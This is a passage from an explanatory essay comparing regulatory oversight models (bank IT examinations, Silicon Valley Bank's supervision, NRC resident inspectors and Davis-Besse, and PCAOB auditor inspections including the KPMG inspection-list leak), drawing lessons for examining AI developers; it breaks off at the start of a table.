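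The problem was probably common, even though ten is a small sample. If the ten were selected at random and half of all examinations complied, nine or more of the ten would fail to comply only about 1% of the time.

Some of the causes were mundane. The FDIC never notified its examiners when the agencies revised the questionnaire and one module in July 2019, and two of the ten examinations used the old forms more than five months later. Nobody had to check an examiner's working papers before the report went to the bank. In a survey of examiners and support staff, 42% called insufficient training a material challenge. Three of the programme's four modules were out of date, and it had no procedures for software supply chain risks, although attackers had used SolarWinds' software to reach about 18,000 customers in 2020.

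Examiners' weak record-keeping affected what banks learned. In one examination, the examiner found deficiencies in how the bank patched its software but didn't enter them in the right fields, so the report's summary of cybersecurity omitted them.

Examiners may have run some tests without documenting them. The inspector general found that two ratings could have been lower if the examiners had completed the items they left blank, but didn't show that any rating was wrong. The FDIC agreed with 16 of the 19 recommendations and partly agreed with the other three. Still, the audit suggests that public authority doesn't guarantee careful work, since some examiners apparently didn't finish the checklist even though they had the legal power to look at everything.

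### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023, after a run on its deposits. Its case is nearly the opposite of the FDIC's, because examiners found many problems. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded in its own review that the bank's directors and managers had failed to manage their risks, and that supervisors hadn't fully appreciated the bank's vulnerabilities as it grew or done enough about the ones they did identify.

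The Federal Reserve had issued the bank and its parent company 54 findings since 2019, and 31 were open when the bank failed. Other banks had around ten, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*.

At least 13 of the 31 open findings were about information technology. The oldest, from June 2019, concerned oversight of the bank's systems. Examiners raised identity and access management in June 2020, and in October 2022 they issued four more findings on the subject, including one on privileged access (accounts that can override normal limits) and one on logging and monitoring. They had also criticised the board and the internal auditors in May 2022. An examiner would want to cover these same areas at a company whose executives might misuse its systems.

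Supervisors were slow to make the bank correct its problems. In 2021, staff told the bank to expect a memorandum of understanding on information technology, then dropped it because they thought policymakers at the time wouldn't pursue it. In August 2022, supervisors rated governance and controls "Deficient-1", which creates a presumption that an informal enforcement action will follow. They began drafting a second memorandum, on governance and liquidity, but it was still a draft when the bank failed seven months later.

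The ratings lagged too. Supervisors rated the bank's management satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021. In late 2021, the team considered rating the parent company Deficient-1, but officials decided they lacked the support for a downgrade so soon after a satisfactory rating.

Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, though no formal policy required either. Resources were also short. Between 2016 and 2022, the industry's assets grew by 37% while the Federal Reserve's supervision headcount fell by 3%. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that the supervisory approach hadn't evolved with the bank's risks. Yet the Federal Reserve Board, which assesses the regional Reserve Banks' supervision, had rated San Francisco's relevant programmes "Effective"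 or better since 2019.

Silicon Valley Bank failed because its bonds lost value and depositors fled, not because of weak technology controls. The case does show what supervisors do with findings, and it is fairly damning, since supervisors had legal powers that no SOC 2 auditor has and mostly didn't use them in time.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 all three agencies have narrowed what counts as a finding. The Federal Reserve went first, in October 2025, when *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Aiken and Williams, 2025) told its staff to concentrate on "material financial risks" and not to focus excessively on processes and documentation that don't threaten a bank's soundness. That December, the FDIC told its examiners to rework or close existing findings to fit a similar focus, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDIC Tells Staff to Narrow Bank Examinations Ahead of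 Final Rule*.

The OCC and FDIC then put the change into a binding rule, which took effect on November 2, 2026, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). Their examiners can now issue an MRA on either of two grounds:

- The bank has departed from generally accepted standards of prudent operation, and this has materially harmed its finances, or could reasonably be expected to do so or to pose a material risk to the deposit insurance fund.
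- The bank has violated a banking or banking-related law. The agencies intend to use this ground only for substantive violations, which include those that involve insider misconduct or self-dealing.

To call something an unsafe or unsound practice, the agencies need more. Unless the harm has already happened, it must be *likely*.

A technology weakness can still qualify as an MRA. The agencies give the example of unsupported operating systems and poor patching, which attackers commonly exploit and which other controls may not make up for. Anything less becomes a "supervisory observation", which the bank doesn't have to act on or show to the board. Examiners can't track whether the bank acts on an observation, and they can't turn it into an MRA merely because the bank has ignored it several times, though they can take the weakness into account in a rating.

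The Federal Reserve didn't join the rule, but it tightened its own standards in May 2026. Before taking enforcement action over an unsafe or unsound practice, staff now need to find an "abnormal probability of abnormal harm" to a bank's finances, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026). If a bank finds a weakness itself and promptly starts to fix it, staff will normally treat the weakness as an observation. Staff also generally have to accept a satisfactory internal audit department's conclusion that a problem is fixed, whereas before they might have tested the fix themselves.

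The rule and the Federal Reserve's memo leave the basic examination cycle of 12 to 18 months unchanged, but the memo reduces other examinations. A senior official must now decide that the benefits of a horizontal review of large banks outweigh its costs. Staff should also rely on other supervisors' examinations of a holding company's banks unless that is "not reasonably possible". Before May 2026, the exception applied only when it was impossible.

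The Federal Reserve Board also planned to cut its supervision division by 30% by the end of 2026, from an authorised 500 people to about 350, according to the Native American Financial Services Association's *Federal Reserve Reducing Bank Supervision Staff By 30 Percent* (2025). Those 500 people are the Board's own staff, whereas the regional Reserve Banks employ most of the examiners who visit banks.

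The OCC and FDIC's main argument is that examiners and managers should spend their time on the risks most likely to cause losses or failures, and they cite Silicon Valley Bank as a reason. Free Malaysia Today's *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount* (2025) reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, described the new approach as sharpening supervision, not narrowing it. The OCC also expects fewer findings to save banks more than $100 million.

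Critics draw a different lesson from the same failure. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve governor who led the Fed's review of it, warned of changes that would "make it harder for examiners to act before it is too late", Ryser reported in *Fed's Oversight Cuts Present Risks To America-Barr*. He also said the staff cuts would make supervisors less able to look ahead, according to American Banker's *Fed memo previews big changes to bank oversight*. Some commenters on the OCC and FDIC's proposal argued that poor policies and procedures are early signs of financial trouble. The agencies replied that this didn't match their experience, and that the new standard would have allowed an MRA about Silicon Valley Bank's exposure to rising interest rates at any time in 2022.

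Only seven of the 31 open findings were about liquidity or interest rates, the risks that brought the bank down, which supports the complaint that supervisors had spread their attention too widely. But examiners had raised those risks, most of them in November 2021, and the findings were still open when the bank failed. The main problem was not whether examiners were allowed to issue findings. According to the staff, the demand for more evidence had slowed them down and sometimes stopped them from acting, so a higher threshold seems more likely to repeat that part of the failure than to fix it.

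The new threshold is better suited to judging a bank's solvency than its executives' conduct. The agencies had proposed to apply the new definition of an unsafe or unsound practice to individuals as well as to banks. They dropped the idea after commenters pointed out that one person's misconduct would rarely do material harm to a large bank, so a senior banker could have escaped any penalty because the employer was big. The old standards still apply to cases against individuals.

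The chief executive's account at Tarn Valley shows what examiners can still act on. If the chief executive used the account to move money to a relative in breach of a banking law, examiners could issue a matter requiring attention (MRA) however small the sum, and the FDIC could pursue the chief executive personally. If the account merely exists and nobody reviews it, examiners would have to argue that it could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm before they could issue an MRA. Otherwise they could only make an observation, and the bank could leave the account as it is.

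## How nuclear inspectors work inside a power plant

Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have offices at nuclear power plants, so plant operators can't count on any notice before an inspection. Bank examiners, by contrast, tell a technology company weeks in advance that they are coming.

The agency began posting resident inspectors to plants in 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island. According to NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*, it wanted to know more about conditions inside plants, check for itself how staff and equipment performed, and respond better to incidents. The agency had about 150 resident inspectors in late 2022, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. On a typical day they read the operators' logbook, watch tests and repairs, and check whether the plant has fixed the problems it has recorded. They also ask employees about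 safety concerns and take their allegations, so a worker who distrusts the managers can speak to an outsider on site.

### What the access rule requires

A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.70 (reproduced on FindLaw), requires a plant's owner to let the NRC inspect records, premises and activities related to its licence. The owner must also provide a rent-free office for the inspectors' exclusive use, close to the plant and private enough that nobody can watch or overhear them. The suggested size for a site with one reactor is 250 square feet, and the NRC supplies its own furniture and phones.

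The rule also gives inspectors "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees, once they have shown identification and met the plant's security and radiation requirements. At power reactors, the owner must also make sure that employees and contractors don't tell anyone else at the plant that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. Without this ban, a guard at the gate could phone the control room, and the inspector would see only how people behave when they expect a visitor.

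The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), the manual in force since July 1, adds that inspectors should avoid predictable hours. They should inspect each site for at least 50 hours a year on weekends, on holidays or between about 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. on weeknights. Those times make up nearly two thirds of the year, so the minimum covers less than 1% of them, which is enough to make staff wonder whether an inspector might arrive but does little else.

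Most sites have two resident inspectors, and sites with three reactors have three. They usually live nearby, which makes it easy to become friendly with the people they inspect. The NRC discourages them from joining social activities that involve plant employees, and they have to disclose any earlier relationships. They also can't recommend a contractor to the plant. The maximum posting used to be seven years and is now ten. Inspectors don't normally return to a plant they have left, and can do so only after at least four years elsewhere. A longer posting gives an inspector more time to learn a complicated plant, but also more time to start seeing things the way its managers do, which is one way regulatory capture happens.

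### Seven cornerstones and a minimum number of samples

Since April 2000, inspectors have worked within a system called the Reactor Oversight Process. It replaced one that people inside and outside the agency considered inconsistent and highly subjective. The new system divides safety into seven "cornerstones", in three groups:

- Reactor safety covers preventing events that could upset the reactor, keeping safety systems ready to respond, maintaining the barriers that hold radioactive material in, and preparing for emergencies.
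- Radiation safety covers protecting workers and protecting the public.
- Safeguards has one cornerstone, security against sabotage and intruders.

Every plant gets the same basic programme, called the baseline inspections. Each procedure sets how often inspectors carry it out and the minimum number of samples they take, where a sample might be one pump test or one repair. The plant's staff have no say in that minimum. Inspectors can take fewer samples if the plant has nothing suitable to inspect, but they need a manager's approval.

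Inspectors also choose the samples. Under the manual, they pick a "smart" sample of whatever could do the most harm to the public, rather than a random one. They identify these items with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how equipment failures and human errors could combine to cause an accident. The reasoning is that a plant that handles its most important work properly probably has sound processes. A smart sample is good for finding dangerous faults, but it can't show what share of all the plant's repairs went wrong, as a random sample could. It also depends on the model, and according to the manual, risk rankings can miss the importance of passive parts, such as a vessel wall, and don't fully capture threats to the barriers.

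Inspectors are supposed to watch people work rather than mainly read procedures, and to use documents and interviews to check what they saw. A SOC 2 auditor, by contrast, spends much of the audit on records of past events.

The NRC also uses performance indicators, which are figures that the plants report every quarter, and follows industry reporting guidelines that it has endorsed. The plants compile these figures themselves, so the baseline inspections check, among other things, that they are accurate and complete.

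An early audit, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Baseline Inspection Program* (2004), found the programme generally sound but poorly documented in places. The agency couldn't document the rationale for its sampling method, and its records didn't fully support its report that it had completed all the baseline inspections in 2002.

### One finding, from a Saturday night to a public letter

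Pellworth, a fictional plant with one reactor, has two emergency diesel generators to run its cooling pumps if the grid fails. On a Saturday night in August 2026, a resident inspector watches technicians test one of them, and it stops after 40 minutes. The inspector finds in the maintenance records that a mechanic fitted the wrong fuel hose in May, so the plant may have had only one dependable generator for three months.

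At this point the inspector has only an observation. It becomes an "issue of concern" if its potential effect on safety or security warrants further work, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains. The inspector then considers whether there was a "performance deficiency", roughly a lapse that the plant should have prevented. There was one here, because Pellworth's own procedure named the right hose.

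Next the inspector decides whether the lapse is more than minor. If the mechanic had fitted the right hose and just forgotten to initial a form, the inspector would tell Pellworth to deal with it. The NRC would normally leave it out of the inspection report and wouldn't track it afterwards.

The wrong hose meets the threshold for a finding, which the NRC grades by colour. Green means very low safety significance, White low, Yellow moderate and Red high. For a generator, the grade depends largely on how much the fault raised the risk of an accident. If the grade is White, Pellworth can appeal. If it doesn't appeal, or loses, the NRC sends it a letter moving it to the second column of the Action Matrix.

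The Action Matrix is a table that sets out in advance how the agency will respond to each level of performance. This is a simplified version of the one in NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026):

| Column | What puts a plant there | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Only Green results, or White findings that the plant identified itself | Baseline inspections only |
| 2 | One or more other White results | An extra inspection of how the plant explained and fixed the problem |
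| 3 | One Yellow result | A deeper inspection, in which the NRC checks for itself how far the problem extends |
| 4 | Several Yellow results or one Red | A broad inspection that includes the plant's safety culture; the owner is expected to appear before the Commission |
| 5 | The NRC has lost confidence that the owner can or will run the plant safely | An order to shut down |

In column 2, Pellworth has to work out why the mechanic fitted the wrong hose and whether other equipment has the same fault. Inspectors then review its analysis, and an NRC manager discusses the corrections with the plant. If they are satisfied, the NRC closes the finding and Pellworth goes back to column 1.

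The result would have been different if Pellworth's engineers had identified the problem themselves. Since early 2026, a White finding doesn't move a plant out of column 1 if the plant identified the problem, although inspectors still review what the plant did about it. The NRC wants to reward plants for looking for their own problems. It also changed the rules at the same time so that several White results together no longer move a plant into column 3.

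Of the 95 reactors that the NRC assessed for 2025, 90 were in the top category and the other five were in the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

The colours measure risk, so they are a poor guide to intent. Suppose the maintenance manager had known about the wrong hose and signed a record saying the right one was in place. The NRC would still grade the hose by its effect on safety, but would deal with the deliberate violation separately, under its enforcement policy. It does the same when someone obstructs its oversight. A regulator concerned about leadership misuse would want a similar rule.

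The NRC also watches for managers who frighten their staff out of raising concerns. The agency normally flags a pattern of human performance problems in its assessment letter only after at least 20 findings in a year. One finding about workers' freedom to raise concerns is enough if it affected more than one person. If either kind of problem persists through repeated letters and other measures fail, senior NRC officials can meet with the company's board of directors.

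The public can see most of this, though the NRC withholds some security information. The NRC publishes its assessment letters and each plant's place in the matrix, and it discusses the results with local people every year. A resident near Pellworth could therefore read about the fuel hose. Bank examination reports, by contrast, are closed to depositors.

### Davis-Besse

On March 7, 2002, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of its reactor vessel. Acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. The lining was not designed to hold the pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If it had given way and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

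The corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years, with two resident inspectors at the plant. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress and was then called the General Accounting Office, investigated why. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) shows that NRC staff had seen a good deal of evidence:

- The reactor's unexplained leakage had risen from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8 in 1998. The owner, FirstEnergy, repaired a valve in 1999, but the leak settled at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons, still well above the old level.
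- Air coolers that had seldom needed cleaning became clogged with boric acid, and workers cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001.
- Radiation monitors clogged hundreds of times, and their filters collected rust.
- During a refuelling shutdown in 2000, a FirstEnergy official says, he showed one of the resident inspectors a report with photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid.

That inspector didn't remember the photographs, but told GAO that he wouldn't have thought the condition significant at the time. The other said he might have read the report and assumed that the company would clean the lid before restarting. FirstEnergy's records wrongly indicated that it had.

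The inspectors could go where they needed to and see the company's reports, but they didn't know what acid and rust on a reactor lid could mean. People elsewhere in the NRC might have known, since the agency had been sending plants warnings about boric acid corrosion for years, but the regional inspector who oversaw the examination of the lid in 2000 hadn't heard of the warnings.

The oversight process made it harder for the right people to notice the leak and rust. The leak was below the legal limit of one gallon a minute, so staff considered it minor. Several inspection reports had mentioned the acid and rust before 2000, but the new Reactor Oversight Process kept minor issues out of reports, and later reports didn't discuss either one. The NRC also rated FirstEnergy a "good performer", which led to fewer inspections and fewer questions. Staff shortages made this worse. The post of senior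 project engineer for Davis-Besse was empty for most of two long stretches between 1997 and 2000, while the regional office concentrated on plants with known problems.

The NRC's inspector general reached similar conclusions in a 2003 inquiry, and found that regional managers knew of recurring acid leaks but sent nobody during the 2000 shutdown to check that the company had fixed them. In *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S*, Collins (2004) accepted on the agency's behalf that Davis-Besse was an "institutional failure". The NRC trained inspectors to recognise acid corrosion and told them to review trends in plants' problems twice a year. Bell (2004), the inspector general, replied in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* that these fixes concentrated on acid and corrosion and did not address the wider failure of communication.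 Bell had a point, because training inspectors to recognise boric acid corrosion might not help them notice a different kind of problem.

### The argument over the delayed shutdown

The NRC also had a chance to stop the reactor sooner. In August 2001, after another plant found cracks in the tubes that pass through its reactor lid, the agency asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by December 31 or justify waiting. An inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its planned refuelling the following spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, then accepted a mid-February shutdown as a compromise.

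The inspector general's first report, in December 2002, concluded that the decision had been driven largely by a desire to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. It also criticised the staff for in effect demanding absolute proof of danger before they would act. The five commissioners who head the agency rejected nearly all of this. Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, called most of the findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". Meserve wrote that the staff had agreed unanimously that a few more weeks posed no significant safety concern. The cracks, by Meserve's account, turned out to be within the range the staff had predicted, but nobody at the NRC who made the decision knew about the hole.

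Meserve, the agency's chairman, was right that the staff had judged the cracks correctly. But GAO couldn't tell whether the decision to let the plant keep running was reasonable, because the NRC hadn't properly documented it and took more than a year to give a rationale. GAO's consultants also found that the agency had underestimated the risk, and that even its own estimate exceeded the level it generally accepted. The NRC was also partly responsible for its staff not knowing about the hole. Its inspectors never passed the report on the rusty lid to their regional managers, so headquarters didn't have the report when it made the decision.

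GAO recommended that the NRC find better ways to spot early signs of trouble and write specific guidance for deciding when to shut down a plant. The NRC disagreed with both recommendations. Davis-Besse restarted in March 2004, after a two-year shutdown that cost FirstEnergy about $640 million.

### The cuts of March 2026

The NRC is now making its largest cuts to inspections since the Reactor Oversight Process began. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) proposed the main changes in February, and the commissioners approved them with amendments on March 25. Together with changes from 2025 and cuts to security inspections, they reduce baseline hours by 38%. For a site with two pressurised-water reactors, the most common type, a 38% cut would reduce inspections from about 2,012 hours a year to roughly 1,250.

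Engineering inspections, in which specialists check whether important equipment still meets its design, are cut the most. King, the agency's top staff official, wanted to replace the existing ones, which average 280 hours a year, with a single 175-hour inspection every year. The commissioners chose to hold it every three years instead (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). That averages about 58 hours a year, a cut of nearly 80%.

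The commissioners were more cautious about another inspection, in which a team checks how well the plant finds and fixes its own problems. This inspection produces more findings than any other procedure. King's staff had suggested folding it into smaller annual checks, but the commissioners kept the team. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* reports that the team will come every three years instead of two, with two inspectors instead of four. Staff calculated the 38% before these amendments, so the actual reduction may differ somewhat.

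The NRC's case is that plants have become safer over 25 years and that some inspections take many hours to find very little. King offers three trends:

- Events that could have been steps towards a serious accident have fallen by about 60% since 2000.
- Sudden reactor shutdowns, or "scrams", since 2020 have averaged about half their rate in the first five years, despite a slight recent rise.
- Findings and indicators worse than Green have averaged about 70% fewer per year since 2015 than in 2000 to 2014.

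The first two are good evidence of improvement, since a scram happens whether or not an inspector is watching. The third is weaker evidence because, as King acknowledges, part of that fall came from changes to how the NRC grades security findings. Less inspection also produces fewer findings. The figures support the claim that the plants are safer now. But the plants improved while the NRC was inspecting them for about 2,000 hours a year, so the figures can't show whether they would stay that safe with far fewer inspections.

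The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* stresses that two resident inspectors will stay at each plant and that owners must still correct every violation. The residents will take over some of the visiting specialists' work and get training for it. This keeps inspectors at the plant every day, but Davis-Besse also had resident inspectors, and they lacked specialist knowledge.

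The commissioners also raised the threshold for calling an issue more than minor, so inspectors will document fewer findings of very low significance. At least one staff member formally objected to the new screening process, but the NRC hasn't published the objection. King argues that the change affects only paperwork, because plants still have to fix the problems. At Davis-Besse, however, written reports were one of the few ways a specialist in another office could have learned about the acid and rust. As a partial remedy, inspectors may still include minor issues when they review a plant's trends twice a year.

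Political pressure is another reason for concern. A May 2025 executive order told the NRC to revise its oversight to "reduce unnecessary burdens", and a 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, had already asked it to find efficiencies. Reducing unnecessary burden was also an NRC goal in 2001, and the inspector general partly blamed that goal for the delay at Davis-Besse. The commissioners disputed this. A regulator can reasonably want to avoid pointless work, but the goal makes it easier to justify dropping an inspection than adding one.

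The commissioners ordered a review of the new engineering inspections after 24 months and a wider assessment of the combined changes. The staff can restore inspections if safety declines significantly. They can also make further changes without a vote, unless most commissioners decide that a change is a matter of policy.

### Letting the plant run its own attack drill

A plan that the NRC's commissioners approved in early April 2026 cuts annual baseline security inspections from 287 hours to between 149 and 170, and replaces eight of the 11 existing procedures with two new ones. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) describes this as a move from checking a list of separate requirements to assessing how well a plant's security performs overall.

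The plan also changes the drills in which a mock force attacks the plant and the plant's guards try to stop it. The NRC has run these "force-on-force" exercises since 1991. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it increased their frequency from once every eight years to once every three, and federal law now requires them at least that often. The drills have to simulate, as far as practicable, the kind of attack the plant must be able to defeat.

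For the cycle that ends in 2028, the NRC will still conduct the drills, but a plant can choose to write the scenario. The agency picks the targets, the routes of attack and the attackers' capabilities, and reviews the plant's scenario. After that cycle, the plant will conduct one drill per cycle, and the NRC will observe and inspect it. NRC staff had recommended two exercises.

This hands part of the test back to the company being examined. The NRC still requires the drill, and Jeremy Groom, then acting director of its reactor office, said in an interview for Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) that the agency would still pick the target. But the plant will have a say in how the attackers get there and will run the exercise itself. This is a little like an auditor naming a control and letting the company choose how to test it. The auditor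 may learn something, but the company can steer the test towards what it does well.

Groom's defence is that operators know their plants better than the NRC does, so their input will make the scenarios more realistic. That could be true if an operator wants to find its plant's weaknesses, but one that wants a smooth drill could use the same knowledge to avoid them. The NRC's reviewers would need to know the site very well to notice. The resident inspectors might notice, if the agency involves them.

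The NRC is also dropping the labels "effective", "ineffective" and "indeterminate" for the outcome of a drill. Groom says the labels made both sides think about winning instead of learning. People probably learn more when they aren't afraid of a bad grade, but the labels also let outsiders see quickly whether the guards stopped the attack. The NRC must still report the results of each evaluation to Congress, in classified and unclassified versions. Those reports will need to describe failures plainly to replace the labels.

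The NRC's staff have until June 2028 to give the commissioners a plan for the handover. They also have to look for unintended consequences of moving away from the mock attackers and equipment that the NRC now provides. For example, mock attackers who were the plant's own employees or contractors might be reluctant to embarrass the company that pays them.

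## How the PCAOB inspects auditors who are paid by their clients

Auditors of listed companies have much the same problem as those mock attackers, because they too are paid by the companies they check. US law allows this but requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors.

Congress created the PCAOB through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the collapse of Enron and other companies. The board also sets auditing standards, as Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* explains. It is a nonprofit corporation, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that regulates US securities markets, oversees it, appoints its members, and approves its budget and standards.

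A listed company has less control over what its audit covers than a company that orders a SOC 2 report. The listed company chooses its auditor, but the audit must cover its financial statements, so it can't commission an audit of its healthiest division and show investors only that. Anyone who proposes a PCAOB-like body for AI auditors would have to decide what the auditors must cover, as well as who inspects them.

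### How an inspection runs

According to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, the board inspects firms every year if they regularly audit more than 100 listed companies, and otherwise at least once every three years, with a few exceptions. It would therefore inspect Marlow Keene, a fictional firm with 140 listed clients, every year.

The inspectors choose which of Marlow Keene's audits to review, and which parts of each. They pick some audits at random and others because they seem risky, and they concentrate on areas that are complex, important to the accounts or often audited badly. The firm can't limit or influence the selection.

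This year the inspectors choose the audit of a furniture retailer and focus on its unsold stock. They read the work papers, in which the auditors recorded what they tested and found, and interview the audit team. The team had valued the stock using a spreadsheet from the retailer, and nothing in the papers shows that anyone tested the spreadsheet.

When inspectors see a possible problem, they first discuss it with the firm and may look at more documents. If they still think there is a deficiency (the PCAOB's word for a finding), they describe it on a comment form, and the firm can reply in writing. The PCAOB then decides whether to include the deficiency in the inspection report, which has four main parts.

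| Part | What it covers | What it might contain for Marlow Keene | Who can read it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I.A | Audits in which the firm gave an opinion without enough evidence | The retailer's stock, valued from an untested spreadsheet | The public |
| I.B | Other breaches of PCAOB standards or rules | A required item missing from a letter to a client's directors | The public |
| I.C | Apparent breaches of the rules on independence, including any that the firm reported itself | A partner who owned shares in a client | The public |
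| II | Defects in the firm's quality control | No routine check that teams test the data clients give them | The public only if the firm doesn't fix the defect |

The firm has 12 months from the date of the report to correct the defects in Part II to the board's satisfaction. If it does, the board never makes them public. This gives firms a strong reason to fix the defects, but investors can rely on a firm for a year without knowing that its quality control is defective.

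Even in Part I, the PCAOB identifies each audited company only by a letter and, usually, its industry, so the retailer's shareholders might never learn that "Issuer F" was their company.

A deficiency in the report carries no penalty in itself, but the inspectors can refer a serious case to the PCAOB's enforcement division, the SEC or another authority.

### Inspectors can question the auditor's leaders but not the client's

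The inspectors also examine how Marlow Keene's leaders run the firm. They may interview the leaders, read their reports and messages, and consider whether the "tone at the top" shows a commitment to good audits. They may also look at how the firm pays, promotes and disciplines its partners, and read a sample of their personnel files. They want to know whether the firm rewards partners more for auditing well or for bringing in business.

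This is a good model for examining a company's leaders, because pay and promotion show what leaders reward, whatever they say in interviews. But if the inspectors find a serious fault in the leadership, they describe it in Part II of their report, and the public won't see it if the firm corrects the fault in time.

PCAOB inspectors have no direct access to the audited company's management or books, only to what the auditor kept and what the company has published. At Marlow Keene, they can establish that nobody tested the spreadsheet, but they can't count the sofas. The PCAOB therefore often can't tell whether a deficient audit missed an error.

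The same limit would matter at an AI developer. If a private auditor had checked who could run an unreleased model, a PCAOB-style inspector would see the auditor's notes but not the developer's access logs, unless the auditor had kept a copy. The inspector might notice that the auditor had taken the chief executive's word. But if the chief executive had given the auditor a convincing false log, the inspector would probably believe it too.

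### How KPMG got the list of audits

The PCAOB keeps secret which audits it will inspect until it notifies the firm. KPMG obtained this information early three years in a row, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), and has admitted the facts.

In September 2014, the PCAOB reported deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it had reviewed in its 2013 inspections. The rate had risen from 34% to 46% in a year, and KPMG made better results a priority. It hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected the firm. Before leaving the PCAOB in April 2015, Sweet copied the list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year, and gave it to his new superiors soon after he started in May. Sweet later testified that David Middendorf, a senior partner responsible for audit quality, had told him to remember where his paycheck came from. The list was of limited use because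 KPMG had already locked nearly all the work papers.

On March 28, 2016, Jeffrey Wada, an inspections leader at the PCAOB who was angry about missing a promotion, telephoned Cynthia Holder, a former colleague who had moved to KPMG, and read her the next list, which named 13 clients. KPMG had already given its opinions on those companies' accounts, but its audit teams were still within the 45 days they had to finish assembling their files. Sweet, Holder and others went through the papers for seven of the banks and suggested changes. To hide the reason, a partner told the audit teams that the review was routine and covered 35 banks.

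Inspectors had often criticised how KPMG audited banks' allowances for loan losses, the money a bank sets aside for loans that may go bad. But in 2016 they had no comments on the firm's audits of general allowances, and they marked as good examples two of the audits that Sweet had reviewed.

In February 2017, Wada passed on a list of 47 audits, this time while the teams were still working on them. Middendorf said the list was "too good not to use". Sweet warned one partner about an inspection, and the partner suspected that the firm had confidential information. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which told the PCAOB.

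### The penalties, and the convictions that didn't last

The SEC charged six people in January 2018 (*Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data*, 2018). KPMG settled on June 17, 2019, agreeing to pay $50 million and hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The settlement also covered cheating by auditors on internal training exams.

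The PCAOB (2022) eventually fined Scott Marcello, the former vice chair who headed KPMG's audit practice, $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved in the case. It had never taken this type of disciplinary action before.

In March 2019 a jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud but acquitted them of conspiring to defraud the SEC. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, and both stayed free while they appealed. In 2022 the appeals court ruled in a different case that a government agency's confidential plans weren't "property", which the wire fraud law requires. In a July 2023 filing attached to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Motion Information Statement*, prosecutors conceded that they hadn't shown the inspection lists to be property either. King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB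 Inspection Leader* (2023) reports that the court sent the cases back for dismissal on December 5, 2023.

Courts also threw out the convictions of the four people who had pleaded guilty, including Sweet and Holder. Holder had already served eight months in prison, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024). A legislature that sets up examiners for AI developers would do well to make it a specific crime to leak the examiners' inspection plans or use leaked ones, since general fraud law may not cover it.

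### What the secret was worth

After KPMG confessed, the PCAOB inspected ten more bank audits to replace the ones KPMG had known about. Six had deficiencies in the audit of the loan loss allowance.

These results aren't strictly comparable with those of the original inspections, because the inspectors chose different banks and may have looked harder after a scandal. Still, six in ten is far from the original results, which were so good that they worried the people who had rigged them. Thomas Whittle, the KPMG partner who oversaw inspections, feared that the firm couldn't explain a return to normal results if it stopped receiving the lists.

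KPMG now locks its work papers within two business days of giving an opinion, which makes it much harder to improve them afterwards. That wouldn't have helped in 2017, when the audits were still under way. A firm that is warned in time can put its best people on the chosen audits and do them properly. Inspectors will then find honest, complete papers that don't reflect the rest of the firm's work. The only protection is to keep the selection secret until the work is finished. At an AI developer, this would mean sealing the access logs that cover a given period before telling anyone which part of that period the examiners want.

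### The fall in deficiency rates

The usual measure of a firm's inspection results is the share of reviewed audits with a Part I.A deficiency. For the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), the combined rate was 26% in the 2023 inspections, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives separate figures for each of these firms and for the next two largest.

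| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits reviewed in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
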